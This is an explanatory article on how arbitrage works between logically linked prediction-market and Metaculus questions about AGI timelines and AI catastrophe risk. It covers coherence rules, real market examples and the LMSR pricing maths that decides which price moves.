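# Arbitrage between linked AI forecasting questions, and which price or estimate moves

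## Linked forecasting questions and what coherence requires

Forecasting questions are linked when their possible outcomes constrain each other, which makes some combinations of probabilities incoherent. For example, if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, arrives by the end of 2028, it will also have arrived by the end of 2031. A forecaster who gives the earlier date a higher probability has therefore made a mistake, which can be spotted without any knowledge of AI. On an exchange, where prices represent probabilities, such a mistake may allow arbitrage, in which a trader buys a set of contracts that makes a profit whatever happens. These trades push the two prices back toward coherence, but the inconsistency alone does not show which price was wrong or which one will move.

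### Shares, prices and estimates

In the basic prediction market contract, a YES share pays $1 if the event happens, a NO share pays $1 if it doesn't, and the losing share pays nothing. One YES share and one NO share are therefore worth exactly $1 together when the question resolves. Polymarket, a large exchange that runs on a blockchain, uses this to issue shares in pairs, creating one YES and one NO share for each dollar traders put in. Whoever holds the winning share at resolution redeems it for that dollar.

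A trader who thinks an event has a 30 percent chance expects a YES share to pay 30 cents on average. As Chen, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) explain in *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing*, that trader expects to gain by buying at any price below 30 cents or selling at any price above it. The market price balances traders who think it too low against those who think it too high, and people usually read it directly as a probability. The economist Charles Manski objected in 2004 that little theory supported this practice. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) responded in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* with conditions under which the price equals the traders' average belief, and showed that the two stay close in a broad class of models. How close depends on how much traders dislike risk and how their beliefs are spread. These results support reading the price as a summary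 of opinion, but they don't show that it is accurate, since the average belief can be mistaken.

One of the two main ways exchanges set prices is through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell. On Polymarket, a bid of 60 cents for YES matches a bid of 40 cents for NO, because together they supply the dollar that creates the two shares. The site normally displays the midpoint between the highest offer to buy and the lowest offer to sell. With a best bid of 34 cents and a best ask of 40, it shows 37 percent, but an immediate buyer pays 40 cents and an immediate seller receives 34. If the gap is wider than 10 cents, the site instead shows the price of the last trade, which may be old. Two displayed probabilities can therefore contradict each other even when no trade at the available prices would make money.

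Order books work poorly when few people trade. Chen and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg problem in which traders stay away because there is nobody to trade with. An automated market maker avoids this problem because it is a program that always quotes a price, which it changes by formula after each trade. The best-known formula is Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR). Manifold Markets' *Maniswap*, a note on the pricing used by a play-money site, describes a simpler rule in which the program holds a pool of YES and NO shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. Suppose the pool holds 3 YES and 2 NO shares, so the product is 6. The probability is the number of NO shares divided by the total, or 40 percent. A trader spends $1 on YES. The program turns the dollar into one share of each kind, which makes 4 YES and 3 NO, and then gives the trader 2 YES shares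 to bring the product back to 6. The pool now holds 2 YES and 3 NO shares, so the probability is 60 percent.

One dollar moved that price by 20 points. In a pool a hundred times larger, the same dollar would move it by about a quarter of a point. A market's liquidity is the amount of money needed to move its price by a given amount.

Metaculus, a forecasting site that many people consult for AGI dates, has no shares. Users submit probabilities, which the site scores against outcomes using a rule meant to reward honest answers. It combines these probabilities into a "Community Prediction", using weights that depend on time. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that the site is not a prediction market, since nobody stakes money on a forecast. A contradiction between two Community Predictions therefore offers no arbitrage. It lasts until enough forecasters revise their answers, and it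 can arise even if none of them is confused, because different people may have answered the two questions.

### The constraints

The simplest link is between a question and its opposite. If the chance of AGI by the end of 2031 is 35 percent, the chance of no AGI by then is 65 percent, and YES and NO prices should add up to $1. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price in Prediction Markets*, say violations of this rule within a single market are rare because most exchanges price both sides together. Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025), in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, found at least one violation in 7,051 of the roughly 17,200 yes-or-no Polymarket questions they examined. These findings may conflict less than they appear to, because most of those 7,051 questions had only a few violations. The method also carried a share's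 last price forward for up to two and a half hours when nobody traded it, which can show a gap that no trader could have used.

Some sets of questions cover every possible outcome, with exactly one question resolving YES. For example, a market on which company will have the top-ranked language model at the end of the year might offer a YES share for each of three companies and one for "any other". Exactly one of the four shares will pay $1, so their probabilities must sum to 1. If the four YES shares cost 95 cents in all, buying one of each guarantees a profit of 5 cents. If they cost $1.08, a trader can instead buy the four NO shares for $2.92. Three of those are certain to pay, which returns $3 and leaves a profit of 8 cents.

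If one event implies another, the first cannot be more probable than the second. A date ladder is a series of questions asking whether the same event will happen before successive dates. An event that happens before one date also happens before every later date, so the probability of AGI by 2031 must be at least the probability of AGI by 2028. The difference between them is the probability that AGI arrives in 2029, 2030 or 2031. The same rule applies to questions about severity, so human extinction caused by AI cannot be more probable than a catastrophe caused by AI.

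Questions about two things happening together obey a product rule:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

A conditional question asks for P(A given B), the probability of A if B happens, and is void if B does not happen. *Introducing Conditional Pairs* describes a version that Metaculus introduced in 2023. Forecasters answer one question assuming the condition holds and another assuming it does not, and the site scores only the answer whose condition came true.

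A trader can enforce the product rule, even though it looks like a definition. Suppose a YES share on AGI by 2040 costs 60 cents. A conditional share on doom (an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction) given AGI costs 20 cents, refunded if AGI does not arrive by then. A trader can copy the conditional share by buying one YES share on "AGI and doom" and one fifth of a NO share on AGI. The copy pays $1 if both happen, nothing if AGI comes without doom, and 20 cents if AGI does not come. The fifth of a NO share costs 8 cents, so the copy costs the same as the conditional share only if "AGI and doom" trades at 12 cents, which is 20 percent of 60. If "AGI and doom" traded at 8 cents, the copy would cost 16, and a trader could buy it, sell the conditional share for 20 and keep 4 cents whatever happened.

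Longer chains multiply the same way. If AGI could lead to a loss of control, and that to catastrophe, the probability of the whole chain is the probability of AGI, times that of losing control given AGI, times that of catastrophe given both. Without a forecast for the conditional question, the constraint is looser. If AGI by 2031 has a probability of 70 percent and an international treaty to pause AI development has a probability of 50 percent, coherence requires only that the probability of both be between 20 and 50 percent.

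The product rule, applied to each side of a condition, gives the total:

P(doom) = P(doom given AGI) × P(AGI) + P(doom given no AGI) × P(no AGI)

If a forecaster gives 60 percent for AGI, 20 percent for doom given AGI, and 2 percent for doom from a lesser AI system given no AGI, p(doom) is 12 + 0.8, or 12.8 percent. A quick check is that the total must fall between the two conditional figures, whatever the chance of AGI. One of Metaculus's first conditional pairs asked whether the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would fall below $1 trillion. The forecasters gave 56 percent if the search engine Bing reached a 5 percent market share and 44 percent if it did not, so an unconditional estimate of 40 or 60 percent would have contradicted these figures. The Forecasting Research Institute also built such links in interviews with 24 experts and skilled forecasters, asking first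 for the probability of AI-related extinction by 2100 and then for earlier events that would serve as indicators.

Averaged forecasts can break these rules even when every forecaster follows them. For example, one forecaster might give AGI 90 percent, doom given AGI 50 percent, and both 45 percent, while another gives 30, 10 and 3 percent. Each is consistent, but their averages are 60 percent for AGI, 30 percent for doom given AGI, and 24 percent for both. The rules require 18 percent for both, which is 30 percent of 60 percent.

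Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, turned rules of this kind into ten tests for AI forecasters. One test requires two wordings of the same question to receive the same probability. Applying it requires reading the settlement terms carefully. Gebele and Matthes point to two markets on the day's highest temperature in New York. One settles by a weather station in Central Park and the other by readings at LaGuardia Airport, so their prices may differ without contradiction.

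### From incoherence to a sure profit

Prices or estimates are coherent if some single probability distribution over all the outcomes could produce them. The term and its link to betting come from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, whose *La prévision* (1937) treated degrees of belief as the odds at which a person would bet. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey had already remarked in passing that someone whose beliefs break the laws of probability could have a book made against them, meaning a set of bets they are bound to lose on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the resulting theorem, which says that if a set of betting odds violates the axioms of probability, some combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss to one side. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no such combination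 exists if the odds satisfy the axioms. So prices at which anyone can buy or sell without fees are coherent exactly when they are free of arbitrage.

Philosophers have long objected that people with incoherent beliefs need not lose anything, since they can decline to bet. This objection matters for forecasting sites, where nobody can bet against the published estimate. It matters less on an exchange, where an automated market maker must trade with anyone who wants to buy or sell, and an offer in an order book binds its owner until someone takes it or the owner withdraws it.

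The date ladder gives the simplest example of the trade. In a hypothetical market, YES on "AGI by 2031" costs 46 cents and NO on "AGI by 2028" costs 41 cents. The NO price implies a 59 percent chance of AGI by 2028, which is 13 points higher than the 46 percent implied for 2031. A trader buys one share of each for 87 cents. Each purchase is called a leg of the arbitrage.

| When AGI arrives | YES on "by 2031" pays | NO on "by 2028" pays | Total | Profit |
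|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the end of 2028 | $1 | $0 | $1 | $0.13 |
| In 2029, 2030 or 2031 | $1 | $1 | $2 | $1.13 |
| Later or never | $0 | $1 | $1 | $0.13 |

Gebele and Matthes give the same construction for the 2028 US presidential election, combining YES on a Republican victory with NO on a victory for J.D. Vance. The two shares together pay at least $1, and $2 if another Republican wins, although Gebele and Matthes describe the payoff as a fixed $1.

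The trader does not have to wait until 2031 if the exchange settles the later question as soon as AGI arrives. If AGI arrives by the end of 2028, the YES share pays then. If it does not, the NO share pays at the end of 2028. However, the two orders go through separately, and Saguillo and colleagues warn that one may succeed while the other fails, which leaves the trader with an ordinary bet on AGI. They estimate that traders nevertheless made about $40 million from arbitrage on Polymarket, both within single markets and between linked ones, in markets that resolved in the year to April 2025.

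Paleka and colleagues measure the size of a contradiction by the largest profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market maker quoting the forecasts as prices. For an event and its opposite, probabilities of 50 and 60 percent miss a total of 100 percent by 10 points, as do probabilities of 89 and 1 percent. By their formula, the second pair guarantees the trader more than five times as much profit, because a point counts for more near 0 or 100 percent. Many estimates of AI catastrophe are in that range.

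### What the sure profit leaves open

The two AGI prices would be coherent if the 2028 price fell from 59 to 46 cents, if the 2031 price rose from 46 to 59 cents, or if both prices moved to 52 cents. The table of payoffs gives no reason to prefer one of these changes, because it contains prices and outcomes but no evidence about AI.

Suppose the true chances of AGI are 30 percent by 2028 and 46 percent by 2031. The 2031 price is then right and the 2028 price is far too high. The 2028 NO share, bought at 41 cents, is worth 70 cents on average, and the 2031 YES share is worth what it cost. If the true chances are instead 59 and 75 percent, the 2028 price is right and the whole average gain of 29 cents comes from the YES share. A trader who holds both shares has the same guaranteed gain of 13 cents and the same average gain of 29 cents in both cases, so they don't need to know which price is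 wrong to profit from the arbitrage. A trader who does know would earn more on average by putting all their money into the mispriced share, but they would be betting on when AGI arrives and could lose money.

Both prices may also be wrong in the same direction. If the true chances are 10 percent for 2028 and 20 percent for 2031, both prices are much too high. The arbitrage still requires buying YES on 2031, which helps make the two prices consistent but pushes the 2031 price up from 46 cents, further from the true chance.

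Arbitrage does not bring the prices to plausible values. The sure profit shrinks as the prices approach each other and disappears when they meet, with the market giving AGI the same probability by 2028 as by 2031. Taken at face value, equal prices imply no chance of AGI arriving in the three years between. Hardly anyone believes this, but the 2031 price will rise above the 2028 price only if traders with a view about AI risk money on it. The arbitrageur's own orders push the 2028 price down and the 2031 price up, and how far each moves depends on how much money is behind it and who else is trading there.

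## Conflicting AI forecasts, real and apparent

Arbitrage brings two prices together only if they contradict each other. Many AI forecasts that seem to conflict do not, usually because their questions define AGI differently. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, compared three forecasts from 2026. The investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report*. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave 2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that could take over the programming at an AI laboratory. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel of experts and skilled forecasters gave a median of 2050 for an AI that outperforms the top tenth of experts on 90 percent of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. One person could agree with both Kokotajlo and the panel, expecting an automated coder in 2028 and the broader system in 2050.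 Nobody can tell whether Benaich's forecast conflicts with the other two, because he did not define AGI.

*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* includes an older example from a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks. Forecasters with strong track records gave about a 1 percent chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Samotsvety, another forecasting group, gave a 31 percent chance that AGI would exist by the same year. The two figures are logically compatible, because Bostrom could keep quiet after AGI arrives or disagree with others about whether it has. But the gap is so large that the two groups probably also disagreed about AI.

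### The Metaculus interval

Some conflicts are harder to explain. The forum post *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compared three Metaculus questions. The median date was April 14, 2026 for the first "weakly general" AI and January 26, 2031 for the first general AI. Forecasters consider an event equally likely to happen before or after its median date. These two dates are about 57 months apart, but the third question's median for the time between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was only 25.82 months. The post and its comments considered several explanations, including mismatched definitions, the behavior of medians, different forecasters on each question and out-of-date answers.

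The definitions do differ. The weakly general system has to pass a fairly easy Turing test, score 90 percent on a set of sentence puzzles, match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT mathematics exam, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. The general system has to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, average 90 percent on a broad set of exam questions, and solve 90 percent of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt. A forecaster who expects slow progress in robotics could put the two dates years apart because of the model car alone.

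The post's author thought that the interval question used the same definition of the stronger system. However, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) asks about superintelligence, for which Metaculus has a much more demanding definition. The AI must be able to do anything people could do in 2021 as well as the best of them, including competing in professional sports and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Such a system could certainly build a model car, so, leaving aside delays in testing and announcing it, superintelligence should come no earlier than general AI, and the interval that ends with it should be at least as long. The forecast for that interval was instead 31 months shorter, so the mismatch in definitions makes the puzzle worse.

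A difference in how the questions define weak AGI could help reconcile the forecasts. The author was not sure which definition the interval question used, and a stricter one would make the interval start later. But a 26-month interval that ends in January 2031 has to start in December 2028, more than two and a half years after the median date for the weakly general system, so the definition would have to be much stricter.

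Another Metaculus interval question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Barnett, 2020), is about the time from weak AGI to a "superintelligent oracle". Its median in October 2025 was 22.4 months, compared with 32.8 for the superintelligence question. These figures are easy to reconcile, because an oracle normally means a system that only answers questions, which could arrive before one that must also win at sports, as the superintelligence question requires.

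One commenter explained the original puzzle without assuming that anybody had made a mistake. The median of a difference need not equal the difference between two medians, even if the same people answer all the questions and each of them is consistent. Three hypothetical forecasters are enough to reproduce the Metaculus pattern almost exactly:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Years between |
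|---|---|---|---|
| First forecaster | 2025 | 2027 | 2 |
| Second forecaster | 2026 | 2031 | 5 |
| Third forecaster | 2030 | 2032 | 2 |
| Median | 2026 | 2031 | 2 |
| Average | 2027 | 2030 | 3 |

The median dates are five years apart, but the median interval is two years, because the second forecaster gives the middle answer for both dates and expects an unusually long interval. Averages do not have this problem, since the average dates are three years apart and the average interval is also three years.

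The table could also describe one person who gives each of the first three rows a one-in-three chance. All three medians then come from a single probability distribution, so they are coherent. The discrepancy would be even larger if the first forecaster expected both systems in 2025 and the third expected both in 2032. The median interval would then be zero, while the median dates would still be 2026 and 2031. The Metaculus medians therefore do not prove a contradiction. Checking whether they arose this way would require individual forecasters' answers to all three questions.

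Most forecasters probably did not answer all three questions. By the autumn of 2026, Metaculus listed about 1,800 forecasters on the weakly general question, 1,900 on the general one and 357 on the interval. At least 1,400 people had therefore given a date for the weaker system without giving an interval. People who forecast superintelligence may also be more likely than others to expect it soon, which would shorten the forecast interval. The forecasts are also very uncertain. The middle half of the probability on the interval question ran from about 8 to 117 months, so an interval of 57 months was well within the range its forecasters considered plausible.

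Stale answers could have the same effect. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reports that the median forecast for weak AGI moved from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year. A forecaster who kept the old median date would have had a date nearly 17 years later than the new one. If forecasters update the weaker system's date before the stronger system's, the gap between the two dates is temporarily too wide. The interval question is less vulnerable because a forecaster who moves both dates ten years earlier does not need to change the interval.

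If stale answers were the main cause, the general AI date should have moved earlier as forecasters caught up. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, wrote the question on the weaker system, and its median in October 2025 provides a point in between:

| | Weakly general AI | General AI | Months between the dates | Interval question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | April 2026 | January 2031 | 57 | 25.8 months |
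| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | 68 | 32.8 months |
| Autumn 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | 38 | 28.1 months |

From October 2025 to the autumn of 2026, the general AI median moved 31 months earlier, while the weakly general one moved by only about six weeks. That fits the stale-answer explanation, but AI also improved quickly during that year, and forecasters may have changed the date for that reason alone. If the change is measured from the forum post instead, the general AI date hardly moved, and the weakly general date moved almost 17 months later, in part because April 2026 passed without the question resolving. Which estimate appears to have adjusted therefore depends on the starting point. The remaining difference of about 10 months is small enough that any of these explanations could account for it.

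### Kalshi's date ladder

On exchanges, a contradiction between dates can be worth money. Kalshi, a US exchange, has a date ladder on whether any company will announce that it has achieved AGI. On March 28, 2026, PredictMarketCap's *Will any company announce that it has achieved Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* displayed these probabilities from it:

| Announcement before | Displayed probability |
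|---|---|
| April 1, 2028 | 51% |
| July 1, 2028 | 48% |
| January 1, 2029 | 56% |
| January 1, 2030 | 57% |
| January 1, 2031 | 62% |

Any announcement before April 2028 is also before July 2028, so the first two figures, unlike the Metaculus medians, are incoherent.

At these prices, a trader could buy YES on July for 48 cents and NO on April for 49. The pair would cost 97 cents and pay at least $1. However, PredictMarketCap, which republishes prices from exchanges, showed only one price for each date, not the offers available to traders. The displayed figures may have been midpoints or the prices of old trades. If each share actually cost 2 cents more, the pair cost $1.01 and did not guarantee a profit. Fees and the cost of tying up money until 2028 would also reduce any profit.

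Kalshi's contracts also appear in Solflare, a cryptocurrency wallet. Solflare's ladder for *When will any company achieve AGI?* has no such problem, with prices of 64 percent before 2029, 71 percent before 2030 and 73 percent before 2031. These prices imply a 7 percent chance that the first announcement comes in 2029 and a 2 percent chance that it comes in 2030. The chance of an announcement during the year, if there has been none before it, therefore falls from about 19 percent in 2029 to about 7 percent in 2030. Traders may have a reason to expect such a sharp drop, but the prices may also be poor estimates, which arbitrage cannot correct.

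### OpenAI and any company

If OpenAI announces AGI before a given date, then a company has announced AGI before that date, so a YES share on OpenAI announcing it should never cost more than a YES share on any company announcing it by the same deadline. In early June 2026, ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?* showed Polymarket's price for OpenAI at 12 percent, with a listed trading volume of $78,000. The any-company price for the same deadline can be much higher, because another company might announce first.

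Kalshi also has a question about OpenAI alone. In April 2026, Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* listed its prices as 15 percent before 2027, 26 percent before 2028 and 44 percent before 2030. A few weeks earlier, PredictMarketCap had displayed 57 percent for any company before 2030. The two 2030 prices are coherent, since they imply a 13 percent chance that another company announces AGI before 2030 and OpenAI does not. Polymarket's price for OpenAI before 2027 was 12 percent, 3 points below Kalshi's, but it was from June, about two months later, when OpenAI had less time left.

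The implication depends on the questions' rules, which differ. Kalshi's any-company question requires an explicit statement, made after the market opened, that the company has "achieved, attained, reached, or developed" AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" do not count. The company must also be publicly traded, or at least two of the listed business news outlets must have covered its profile or finances. The OpenAI question has a one-sentence rule and resolves YES if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. Polymarket uses UMA, an outside system in which a proposed outcome stands unless another person disputes it. These procedures could produce different outcomes for the same statement.

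Several statements in 2026 came close enough to an AGI announcement to make this a practical problem. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026) put the phrase in its headline. But Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) recounts that when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman avoided a direct answer and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A lenient judge might count this as an announcement under the one-sentence OpenAI rule, but it is hard to count under the any-company rule because Brockman did not say that OpenAI had achieved AGI.

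According to 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had told investors a week earlier that AGI had been achieved for many tasks. Nvidia plainly qualifies as a company under the any-company rule, but the rule does not specify whether a claim limited to many tasks is enough.

Suppose an OpenAI YES share costs 15 cents and an any-company YES share with the same deadline costs 10. A trader buys YES on any company for 10 cents and NO on OpenAI for 85, expecting at least $1 back on 95 cents. If the judges accept a vague OpenAI statement for the first market but reject it for the second, both shares pay nothing and the trader loses all 95 cents. A 5 percent chance of such a split would wipe out the 5-cent profit. A larger price difference between two similar questions gives a trader more reason to suspect that their rules differ.

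A misleading report could move the price of a contract on an AGI announcement for a few hours, even if every trader's view of the technology stayed the same. In November 2026, a clip spread online in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seemed to announce that the company had reached AGI. 金融界's *奥特曼宣布AGI已实现？* (2026) reported that people had taken the remark out of context. Altman had been asked whether OpenAI's AI could already improve itself, and had answered that, as with AGI, there was no clear line to cross.

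### Announcement and arrival

Both Kalshi questions are titled as forecasts of when AGI will be achieved, but their rules concern only what companies announce. AGI could be announced without being achieved, or achieved without being announced. A company could announce AGI before most researchers would agree that it exists, because AGI has no shared definition and the claim attracts attention. Siegler calls AGI a marketing term, and 新智元 argues that OpenAI needs to claim it before its planned 2027 stock market listing. Alternatively, a laboratory might keep AGI secret or, for the reason Altman gave, never find the right moment to declare it. A government might also build it, and Metaculus forecasters gave an 11 percent chance that the group responsible for the first AGI would be part of a government project.

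These differences are large enough to explain an apparently serious conflict. Kalshi's ladder gives a 73 percent chance that a company announces AGI before 2031. Metaculus' median for general AI is November 2030, which implies a chance of just over 50 percent by the same deadline. If both are right, there is at least a roughly 20 percent chance that a company announces AGI before 2031 while Metaculus' tests remain unmet. That is easy to believe, since a company can announce AGI without passing those tests, which include building a model car. Even if Metaculus had shares to buy, buying general AI there and selling an announcement on Kalshi would be bets on two different events.

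### Checking a set of catastrophe estimates

Metaculus also has enough related questions to check an estimate of p(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Such a catastrophe usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. In October 2025, 104 forecasters put the risk at 40 percent if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2029, and at 29 percent if it arrived in the 2030s. The same question still showed a 53 percent risk if AGI arrived before 2025, but forecasters had little reason to update that figure, because AGI had not arrived by then.

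The general AI question supplies the dates. In the autumn of 2026, its forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of general AI by March 2028, 50 percent by November 2030 and 75 percent by October 2036. At least 25 percent of the probability therefore falls before 2030, and at least 75 percent before 2040. The lowest total risk these figures allow comes from putting exactly 25 percent before 2030 and another 50 percent in the 2030s:

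0.25 × 40% + 0.50 × 29% = 10% + 14.5% = 24.5%

The total would be higher if AGI arrived earlier, since the risk is higher before 2030, and AGI after 2039 could only add to it. The date and risk forecasts were made at different times, which matters because the general AI date moved so much. The October 2025 median of June 2033 implies at least a 50 percent chance of arrival before 2040, so the minimum falls to half of 29 percent, or 14.5 percent. Anyone who accepts one of these sets of numbers and also gives a p(doom) of 5 percent has incoherent forecasts, as long as "doom" covers everything the risk question does.

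The Metaculus question "Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?" stood at 1 percent, with 168 forecasters. The probability of existential catastrophe can be much higher than that, because extinction within five years is only one kind. Combined with the 24.5 percent minimum, the 1 percent figure implies that people are still alive five years after AGI in at least 95 percent of existential catastrophes. In those cases, humanity would have to die out more slowly or survive in a permanently diminished state.

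Some forecasters may believe exactly that. On a related question, the median forecast for the human population five years after AGI was 8.79 billion, with only a 25 percent chance of fewer than 8.4 billion. But that question had just 41 forecasters, and different people may well have answered the questions on existential risk and extinction. Those who forecast existential risk by arrival date may worry more about AI. Forecasters also have little to gain from correctly predicting extinction, since nobody would be left to score them. Someone who thinks that most AI catastrophes would kill everyone quickly cannot accept all of these numbers, but could make them consistent by either raising the 1 percent or lowering the 40 and 29 percent.

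## The case that the thinner market moves

When two prices really contradict each other, the simplest theory is that liquidity alone determines which one moves. An arbitrageur buys the same number of shares in both markets, which moves the price further in the market with less money behind it. This happens even if no trader knows anything about AI. If automated market makers set both prices, anyone can calculate the result before the first trade.

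### How an LMSR price moves

Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, set out the theory of the LMSR, the automated market maker for which this calculation is easiest. For a yes-or-no question, the program keeps track of qY and qN, the numbers of YES and NO shares it has sold, and calculates a cost function from them:

C = b ln(exp(qY/b) + exp(qN/b))

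A trader pays the amount by which the trade increases C. The price of a very small purchase of YES is therefore the rate at which C rises with qY:

p = exp(qY/b) / (exp(qY/b) + exp(qN/b))

The NO price has qN on top instead, so the two prices always add up to $1. Dividing the YES price by the NO price and taking the natural logarithm gives a much simpler equation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = (qY − qN)/b

The left side is the log-odds of the event, which is 0 at 50 percent, −1.39 at 20 percent and −4.60 at 1 percent. Buying x YES shares adds x to qY and so raises the log-odds by x/b at any starting price. Buying x NO shares lowers the log-odds by the same amount. Doubling b, the market's liquidity, halves the effect of every trade.

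Somebody has to pay for this liquidity, because the program can lose money to its traders. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (Chen, Fortnow and colleagues, 2008) gives the maximum loss as b times the logarithm of the number of outcomes, if all outcomes start out equally likely. For a yes-or-no question, that is about $69 when b is 100 and $693 when b is 1,000. Hanson describes a patron who covers the loss in return for the information in the bets. The patron's loss depends on how far the final price is from the first one, not on how many people traded.

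### Where two prices meet

Suppose two LMSR markets ask whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2031, under the same rules. The first has liquidity b1 and log-odds L1, and the second has liquidity b2 and higher log-odds L2. An arbitrageur buys x YES shares in the first and x NO shares in the second. One share of each pair is certain to pay $1, so the guaranteed profit grows until the next pair would cost a full dollar, which happens when the two prices are equal:

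L1 + x/b1 = L2 − x/b2

Solving for x gives the number of shares to buy in each market, and substituting it back gives the log-odds at which the prices meet:

x = (L2 − L1) × b1b2/(b1 + b2)

Final log-odds = (b1L1 + b2L2)/(b1 + b2)

The prices meet at the average of the two starting log-odds, weighted by liquidity. In the following example, the first market has ten times the liquidity of the second:

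| | First market | Second market |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity (b) | 1,000 | 100 |
| Starting price of YES | 20% | 40% |
| Starting log-odds | −1.386 | −0.405 |
| Arbitrageur's purchase | 89.2 YES shares for $18.48 | 89.2 NO shares for $62.25 |
| Change in log-odds | +0.089 | −0.892 |
| Final price of YES | 21.5% | 21.5% |

The arbitrageur spends $80.73 and is certain to receive $89.17, for a profit of about $8.40. The first price rises by 1.5 points and the second falls by 18.5.

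If the first market instead has a b of 100 and the second a b of 1,000, the arbitrageur buys the same number of shares, but the prices meet at 37.9 percent. That is 16 points higher than before, although nobody has changed their mind about AGI. If the two markets have the same b, the prices meet at 29 percent. That is slightly below the midpoint of 30 because the prices are averaged in log-odds, which makes more difference when probabilities are small. Two equally liquid markets that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 and 10 percent would meet at 3.2 percent, compared with an ordinary average of 5.5.

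An LMSR price depends only on the total number of shares sold, so it makes no difference whether one arbitrageur does all the trading or fifty people each do a little. According to Chen and Fortnow's paper, Hanson suggested running separate market makers for overlapping groups of questions and relying on traders to synchronize them by arbitrage.

Dudík, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Log-time Prediction Markets for Interval Securities*, designed an exchange that does the arbitrage itself. Their formula for the size of the trade is equivalent to the one for x above. In their example, one market prices the lower half of a range of numbers at 50 percent, while another divides the range into quarters and prices the lowest two at a total of 60 percent. If both markets have the same b, the exchange buys the lower half in the first market and sells the two quarters in the second until both prices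 are 55 percent. The same conflict could arise between a yes-or-no question on AGI by 2031 and a question on the year AGI arrives.

### Order books

Kalshi and Polymarket use order books, so they have no b. Instead, the standing offers near the current price determine how far a trade moves it. An LMSR market at 20 percent with a b of 1,000 sells about 61 YES shares before the price rises by one point, so an order book with 61 shares for sale at each cent just above 20 takes about as much buying to move. At a price of p dollars, the equivalent b is roughly 100p(1 − p) times the number of shares offered at each cent.

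Trading volume is not a substitute for this figure. The $78,000 listed for Polymarket's question on an OpenAI announcement, for example, measured past trades, not how many offers stood near the current price.

Prices in an order book also move less smoothly than prices set by a formula. An order states a price and a maximum number of shares, as the course notes *CS269I* explain, so a single large order can hold a price still. Suppose one exchange has 500 YES shares for sale at 21 cents. On another, traders bid 40 cents for 30 shares, 37 cents for 30, 30 cents for 40, 22 cents for 50 and 20 cents for 100. An arbitrageur buys 150 shares at 21 cents on the first exchange and takes the other side of the four highest bids on the second, for a profit of $14.60. The best bid on the second exchange falls from 40 to 20 cents, while the offer on the first stays at 21. With LMSR, the price would have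 moved at least slightly in both markets.

Some sites combine the two systems. Before its automated market maker trades, Manifold fills any orders that users have left at a chosen price. In the site's example, a user who thinks there is at most a 30 percent chance of people reaching Mars before 2030 leaves an order to buy NO at 30 percent. The price cannot rise above 30 percent until other traders have filled the order. A user with enough play money can therefore make the price of a thinly funded question as hard to move as that of a deep one, at least in one direction. But users can cancel their orders, so this depth may disappear just as an arbitrageur arrives.

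### Date ladders and conditional questions

The formula for the meeting point also works for a date ladder. In the earlier example, the prices implied a 59 percent chance of AGI by 2028 and a 46 percent chance by 2031. Arbitrage brings them together at 57.8 percent if the 2028 market has ten times the liquidity of the other, and at 47.2 percent if the 2031 market does. The final price of AGI by 2031 can therefore be above or below 50 percent, depending on which market has more liquidity.

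Unlike equivalent questions, questions that differ only in their deadline can have different prices, as long as the later deadline's price is at least as high as the earlier one's. If good news about AI raises the 2028 price above the 2031 price, arbitrage pulls the 2031 price up. If the news raises only the 2031 price, the two prices remain consistent, so arbitrage doesn't raise the 2028 price, however deep the 2031 market is. When the prices for several successive dates are out of order, arbitrage can force them all to a single price, whose log-odds are again the liquidity-weighted average of the group's log-odds.

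The product rule involves three markets. In the earlier example, "AGI and doom" cost 8 cents, but the prices of AGI by 2040 (60 cents) and doom given AGI (20 cents) implied 12 cents. Arbitrage raises the price of "AGI and doom" and lowers the other two prices until the "AGI and doom" price equals their product.

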